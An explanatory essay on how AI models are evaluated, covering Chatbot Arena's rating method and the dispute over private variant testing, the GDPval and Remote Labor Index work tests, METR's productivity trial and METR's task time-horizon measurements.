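P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A 20-point lead gives only 53%. A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, giving less weight to each vote on a pair of models that the site showed often.

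The formula can compare models that have never been paired. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that strength is a single quantity. But one model may be better at code and another at poetry, so the result depends on what visitors ask. Their questions change over time; Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena retired before such a shift keeps a rating based on the older mix.

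Chance also affects the ratings. After 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11 points. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow.

### Live prompts that repeat

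A developer can't train on questions that nobody has asked yet, but it can train on last month's, which may be very similar. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 short conversations that the site had sent to models from the AI company Cohere. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% with close copies included. Removing duplicates shrank the collection by a fifth on average. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how often a very common prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The limit doesn't stop a developer from learning what visitors typically ask and which answers they prefer.

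Some developers have much more of this material than others. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

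LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, says the site shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also says the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the study's total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To test how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy had the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

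| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU's exam questions did not improve. LMArena fairly objected that the 112% doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's (a correlation of 98.6%), but that may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

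Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of possible overfitting. The scores are weak evidence, because multiple-choice exams don't test how well a model answers open questions. The extra training may have made the model more useful in ordinary conversation. A test on chat prompts from a different source would have been a better check.

### Testing 27 variants and publishing one

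The study's best-known finding is about private testing. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names, see the results and publish a score only for the version they release. Singh and colleagues tracked these entries from January to March 2025 and counted 10 from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose ten variants each have a true rating of 1,300, and the ratings estimated from votes have a standard error of 10 points. A single variant has a 6.7% chance of scoring at least 15 points too high. The chance that none of the ten scores that high is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So the best score is above 1,315 about half the time, and its average is also about 1,315.

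For any number of variants, the expected excess is the standard error multiplied by a known constant, if the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Variants tested | Constant | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. A user would hardly notice a 20-point difference between models, but it can matter on a crowded leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so the standard error was about 10, as in the invented example.

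LMArena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That's true, but a developer who published only the 1,069 score would gain four places from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference.

The study also simulated the effect, but this evidence is weaker. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method above gives about 14 points if each variant gets 3,000 votes, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable for variants of equal skill.

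Real variants differ in skill, so testing many also helps a developer find one that voters truly prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit. It also says the bias disappears as new votes arrive, which is true if enough arrive. If a final score combines equal numbers of old and new votes, a 20-point excess only shrinks to 10.

Whether all developers had the same opportunity is disputed. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. They are not neutral, since eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

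### What voters reward

Even a real gain in rating may only mean that a model has become better at pleasing voters. In April 2025 Meta's leaderboard entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version Meta had customised to appeal to people, not the one it had released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the platform said Meta should have made this clearer. The platform published over 2,000 of the entry's match-ups, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

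Voters may also favour answers that are long or neatly formatted. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control" in August 2024 to adjust ratings for the length of answers and how many headings, bold passages and lists they contain. It adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimates from all the votes how much each one helps an answer win. Suppose a long-winded model beats a rival 60% of the time, but would win only 52% if their answers had the same style. Style control would cut its lead from about 70 rating points to 14.

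The adjustment covers only features that a program can count, so flattery, charm and confident mistakes can still win votes. The adjustment can also be unfair to a model whose long answers win because they contain more useful information. Arena has since found other biases, and in May 2026 it began correcting for two that affect votes collected during ordinary one-model chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been using.

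Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But the visitors are self-selected, and many are software developers. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. A vote also records only which answer someone preferred. If both answers contain the same error, one can still win, so a high rating doesn't measure how often a model is right.

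Arena now uses other evidence for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, launched in June 2026, records signs of success or trouble, such as file downloads and repeated attempts. These measures can also be flawed. A "steerability" score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026.

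### Arena's rules and income after the complaints

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The latest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, meet one of them fully.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules as of October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result permanently | Not adopted: Arena sends results privately to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing |
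| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: developers can test several, as capacity allows |
| Remove closed and open models at equal rates | Not adopted: the rules contain no such requirement |
| Show models fairly, giving priority to uncertain ratings | Partly adopted: chances are "typically uniform", with exceptions for user experience |
| List every model removed | Adopted: Arena has kept a public list since June 2025 |

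The list of removed models fixes a problem that Singh and colleagues had found. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

Arena has also partly addressed private testing. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. LMArena's original plan was narrower, covering only cases with more than 10 variants. But Arena doesn't specify in its rules how many new votes are enough, or promise to discard the old ones. The label also doesn't show how many variants the developer tried.

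The other change responds to the Llama 4 episode. A developer that wants a score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a public model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). The newer rules no longer mention this option.

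The complaint about unequal data also remains largely unanswered. Arena still shares conversations with developers to help them improve their unreleased models, so a company that tests more variants can collect more data. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. Its *FAQ* states that it sells evaluations to model developers and other businesses. Constantin reports that this service, launched in September 2025, had brought annualised revenue to $100 million by June 2026. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) describes a January funding round, led by Felicis and the University of California's investment office, that valued Arena at $1.7 billion. In October, Arena raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners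 and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

FrontierMath had a similar conflict of interest, but its main funder was a single AI company. Arena has a wider range of customers, so it has less reason to favour any one of them. However, all model developers benefit from being able to keep poor results private, and a rule against that could lose Arena business. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation, but they can't see the scores of variants that developers chose not to release.

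## Paid professional work as the test

Two tests from the autumn of 2025 gave models work that people do for money, unlike Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's almost half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects.

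### How OpenAI turned jobs into tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. To identify these, they had GPT-4o label each task in the US Labor Department's job descriptions as digital or not, and required a digital share of at least 60%. People in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and audio technicians, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

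People from these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and an average of five reviewers checked each task. A model receives a written request, usually with reference files, and must return a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a PDF. The writers estimated that an average task would take an expert about seven hours.

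*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reproduces one of its tasks. The model plays the sound technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan to send to each venue. The plan must show the microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers for five musicians, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. The request specifies details such as the angle of the drummer's speaker.

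OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of the tasks and based its results on those tasks. Other experts from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model did every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human version.

The experts could sometimes guess which was which. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the models' style. OpenAI's own models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

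### What a win or a tie is worth

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 came top, winning or tying against the human professionals 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 reached about 39%, and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. OpenAI published this ranking even though a competitor came first, which counts in the test's favour.

By April 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, GPT-5.4 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. If OpenAI still used the 220 public tasks, the margin of error on each score is up to 5 points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

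A win-or-tie rate of 50% sounds like equality with the professional, but equality is actually somewhat higher. If two workers are equally good and a share t of their comparisons end in a tie, each wins half of the rest, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) splits GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% into 60% wins and 14% ties. With 14% ties, a model that won as often as it lost would score 57%, so by February the experts clearly preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professionals'.

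OpenAI had further experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost in 2025, and their ratings varied widely. Most often they called the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% of ratings they thought the model's version was better. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covered harmful mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

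Those few catastrophic failures matter a great deal to an employer. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so the 3% of losses that were catastrophic make up about 1.8% of all tasks, or one in 55. At one task per working day, that is a catastrophic mistake about every eleven weeks, even if none of the model's other work was harmful. The win-or-tie rate counts such a mistake the same as a loss caused by a slightly less engaging slide deck.

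Appearance also affects the score. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When OpenAI told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that formatted files make up over 80% of the products, which helped Claude Opus 4.1 score high overall even though it was far behind humans on plain text. Clients care about layout, but a buyer who needs sound legal reasoning can't tell how much of the score reflects layout.

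### Freelance projects from brief to delivery

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected projects that people had already completed. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work, and paid an average of $41 for a past project's brief, input files and finished product. After adding some work from elsewhere and removing unsuitable projects, they had 240. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, but half cost $200 or less.

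In one of the longer projects, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features. Other projects involve architecture, video, music, web design or data analysis. The team published ten projects and keeps the other 230 private.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, judging as a "reasonable client" would. To pass, the AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and be something the client would accept. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

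In October 2025 the commercial agent Manus had the highest pass rate, with 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed five, and GPT-5 passed four. The successes were mostly cheap jobs. Manus's six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value of the projects. Many failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

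The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) give 16.1% for Fable 5, so the Center may have corrected its figure.

Some of the rise may come from better elicitation, since the Center used a stronger scaffold for the new models. Brand and Burnham learned that agents at first had one hour for each project and little relevant software. But the Center and Scale AI had fixed much of this before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%, so most of the rise probably comes from the newer models themselves.

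### How one model can score 85% and 6%

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that experts wrote for the test | Mostly projects that freelancers had sold to clients |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Standard | At least as good as the human version in an expert's eyes | As good as the human version and acceptable to a client |
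| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Longer projects offer more chances to fail, and an average freelance project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task. If each project consisted of four GDPval-sized parts, GPT-5.5 got each part right 84.9% of the time, and one failure ruined the project, GPT-5.5 would still complete about 52% of projects (0.849⁴). Length therefore can't explain a score of 6.3% unless the parts are also harder.

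APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, supports this. Its banking, consulting and legal tasks take people about two hours, yet Brand and Burnham report a top score of only 30% in February 2026, well below the scores on GDPval's longer tasks. Mercor used language models to help make the tasks harder, and it hides the relevant files among unrelated ones.

File types probably matter more than length. Models are much better at writing than at judging whether a 3D object looks right from every side, and an agent can't correct mistakes it can't see. Some agents also had to use weaker substitutes for Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on the Linux desktop they were given. Others had to create video with a separate Google model, Veo 3, which had trouble with lettering.

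The Remote Labor Index judges work by whether a client would accept it, which makes it more lenient than GDPval about quality but stricter about completeness. An AI's product can pass with slightly lower quality if a client would still accept it, whereas on GDPval a slight preference for the human version counts as a loss. But a freelance project with a missing part usually fails, for example if the client ordered five animations and received four, while GDPval's graders can prefer an incomplete report that is better written.

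Both scores also depend on which work the testers left out. Mazeika and colleagues had to show each product to evaluators in a web browser, so they excluded jobs such as back-end programming, whose results can't easily be seen. That gave more weight to multimedia work, where models are weak. OpenAI chose well-paid office occupations for GDPval, which gave more weight to the documents that models are good at producing. Neither score measures the share of the economy, or even of remote work, that AI can do.

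### Paying experts, or asking another model

Expert grading is expensive. GDPval needs nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison takes over an hour. If experts do them separately, grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, which would cost more than $90,000 at the median wages OpenAI uses. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index average only 11 minutes per project, partly because they can reject corrupted files quickly. Having three evaluators grade each of an agent's 240 projects therefore takes about 137 hours in total. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that evaluators will agree less often as the AI's work becomes more complex, and suggest that more experienced evaluators and more time per project could counter this.

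Experts also disagree with each other. On GDPval, two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Averaging many judgments cancels out individual tastes, but not a preference most experts share, such as one for attractive slides.

The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, which sounds far better but is hard to interpret because nearly every product fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the products would agree about 95% of the time. The team also rechecked every product that passed, which is a better safeguard.

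To save money, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to grade GDPval. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21 points above. The grader was also less reliable on strong OpenAI models, and other research has found that models favour their own answers. It couldn't grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access. The research organisation RAND warns of similar problems with AI graders, including bias and poor agreement with experts in specialised fields.

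Artificial Analysis uses AI grading for a public ranking called GDPval-AA. It gives models the 220 public tasks with the same scaffold, and AI judges compare the results of two models at a time to produce ratings on a chess-style scale like Chatbot Arena's. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a June 2026 revision that replaced a single judge with three leading models in rotation and set the human professionals' work at about 1,000 points. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick objected to the AI judges and the unclear human rating.

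Comparing the AI judges' ratings with the experts' results gives his objection some support. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a release page from July, no longer lists the win-or-tie rate and gives GDPval-AA ratings instead. It puts GPT-5.5 at 1,494 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962. If humans are at 1,000, GPT-5.5 should beat them about 94% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 45%. The experts' judgments had given the models win-or-tie rates of 84.9% and 67.3%. The AI judges therefore put the two models much further apart than the experts did, and placed Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly below the human professionals instead of above them.

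The scaffolds differed, which could explain part of this. The judges may also apply the same preferences more consistently than a varied group of experts, so that a small advantage wins almost every time. In either case, a GDPval-AA rating can't be converted into the rate at which an expert would prefer a model's work.

The current version of the test uses one DeepSeek model, set at 1,600 points, as the reference instead of humans. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Their margins of error are about 26 points, so the scores don't show which of the three is best.

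Artificial Analysis has since dropped GDPval-AA from its main index, as its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page shows. The largest work test in the index is now AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 private tasks. Developers can't practise on these tasks in advance, whereas they can practise on GDPval's public requests. The judges also assess task success, analysis quality and presentation separately, which makes it harder for good layout to hide weak content.

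### Work without colleagues or follow-up questions

Winning every GDPval comparison would not show that a model could hold any of the 44 jobs, because Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to people, unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management and anything else that needs contact with a client or a team.

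The tasks that remain are unusually clear. Graders judged 89% of GDPval's requests to be well specified, and the model gets the files it needs or can find them on the web. In an office, someone has to notice that a report is needed, find last year's figures and ask the manager when it is due. OpenAI tested part of this difference by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing hints such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context, which a human worker could have asked for.

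Fixed tasks also become outdated. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public GDPval tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

They expect that if models score high on such tests, people will delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, much as programmers already do, which would change their jobs greatly but not eliminate them.

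### From a model's score to a worker's time

Whether delegation saves time depends on the checking. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for a simple routine, in which an expert asks the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. An average task takes a person 404 minutes. GPT-5 finishes in about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster. But reviewing its work takes 109 minutes, and it fails 61% of the time, so the expected total is

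4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The 90-fold advantage shrinks to a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, the same routine takes longer than working without AI. If GPT-5.5 needed the same time and its success rate were 84.9%, the total would fall to about 175 minutes, and the expert would spend more than 60% of that time checking.

This estimate assumes that the expert can recognise bad work and never reuses any of it. It also ignores the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the expert misses. Only an experiment with people doing their real jobs can show how long they take.

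In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They did 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

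Random assignment matters because programmers who choose when to use AI may save it for easy tasks, which would make it seem to speed up work more than it does. An earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), also used random assignment but gave everyone the same exercise, writing a small web server as quickly as possible. This makes results easy to compare across people, but the exercise resembles a benchmark item more than a day's work on a large program the developer knows well.

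The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

A benchmark could not have found this. It gives the model the whole task and records whether the result passes, whereas the trial also counted the time people spent writing prompts, waiting, reading the output and repairing it. In METR's later review of AI patches, maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests, which shows why repairs could take so long. The trial also shows that workers can report that AI saves them time when it actually slows them down.

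The result comes from only sixteen people, so how well each of them used the tools could affect the average. They had only moderate experience with AI, and practice might have made them faster. They also knew their projects well, so a model could help them less than it would help a newcomer, and the projects' high standards left more of the model's output to fix. Becker and colleagues examined 21 such factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. The biggest limitation is that the models are from early 2025 and much weaker than those of late 2026, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today.

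Repeating the trial has become harder because it requires people to do some of their work without AI. Programmers who depend on AI may refuse to take part, or may hold back the tasks they would least like to do by hand. Those are probably the tasks where AI saves the most time, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful. METR had this problem in a follow-up trial and announced in February 2026 that it would change the design. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

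## METR's time horizon: measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, which ran the trial with programmers, is best known for a chart that measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The measure is meant to make very different models comparable. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that Humanity's Last Exam is plainly harder than MMLU, but that it is hard to say by how much. Human working time can be used to compare models ranging from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, to those that can finish a day's programming.

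### Timing people, then models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, using a graphics chip. A program scores every task.

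The team hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (for n attempts, the nth root of the product of their times). One very slow attempt raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the team had no timings and estimated the length itself.

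Models then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers choose a scaffold using a small separate set of tasks, so that they don't tune it to the main set. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on tokens and time. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

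The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to sixteen.

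Suppose an invented model attempts five tasks six times each.

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 79% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 21% |
| 64 hours | 0 | 6% |

A program tries values of h and β until it finds the pair that makes these results most probable. Here, β ≈ 0.97 and h, the model's 50% horizon, is 4 hours. METR's real calculation also gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

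### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × 4^(−1/β), which for the invented model is about 58 minutes, roughly a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% one.

Part of the reason is that a longer task offers more chances to make a fatal mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether success rates fall exponentially as tasks get longer, like radioactive decay. If a model had the same small chance of ruining the task for each minute the work takes a human, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or about a third, because 0.5^0.32 is 0.8. Steady decay therefore explains only part of the gap.

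Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty, and a model may fail some short ones every time. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 50% success rate at that length is therefore an average across tasks, many of which the model always completes or always fails, so retrying a failed two-hour task would often not help.

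The 80% horizon can also rise when a model does worse. If the invented model's two successes on the 16-hour task became failures, its 50% horizon would fall from four hours to about two and a half. But the fitted curve would become steeper, which would raise the 80% horizon slightly, from 58 minutes to 60.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they apply to tasks of typical difficulty for their length, and unusually hard tasks lower reliability more than unusually easy ones raise it. The size of that correction is doubtful, since METR fits each curve to easy and hard tasks together, so some of the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. By the post's estimate, the correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it shifts every model's horizon by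 a similar factor.

METR doesn't publish time horizons at 99% reliability. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could determine the result.

### From minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's estimates for some well-known models. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, a member of METR's staff.

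| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

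METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The intervals get wider down the table because fewer tasks are hard enough for the model to fail. Only 19 of the software tasks were longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, a January 2026 note from METR said its author had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

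METR published updated measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The updated tests include much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information for the main results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the leading models' time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

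These figures fit the earlier ones. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But "about a week" is hard to use without an interval. The top of Claude Opus 4.6's interval was more than 12 times the bottom. An interval half as wide on a logarithmic scale, centred on a 40-hour week, would still run from about 21 hours to about 75.

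Press reports also make the growth look steadier than it was. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but Kwa and colleagues found seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240) for 2019 to early 2025. With the January 2026 tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is therefore faster than the long-run trend but not evidence of a further speed-up.

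The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For models since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on METR's first set of tasks and every 131 days on the later set. METR had no strict rule for selecting the new tasks, and it thinks they came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Switching to the later set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%.

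Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that the horizon would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and the current pace continues, that will happen in the spring of 2027.

### A week of which work?

A one-week horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster. It also doesn't mean that a model can do any given week of human work, even half the time.

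METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a one-week horizon in programming could have a horizon of minutes in another field. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to score the result. Kwa and colleagues rated many of them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. However, models were improving about as fast on the messier half as on the rest.

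The time horizon also compares models with people who are new to a project. When METR tried its method on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A problem that takes a contractor a 40-hour week might therefore take an experienced employee about two to eight hours. An employer deciding whether to delegate the problem would care about the employee's time.

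This difference bears on the sharpest criticism of the chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google released on how their models handle employees' real tasks. The 80% success horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. The extrapolations for the same models are 41 and 33 times longer. Naam concludes that the charts badly misrepresent what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

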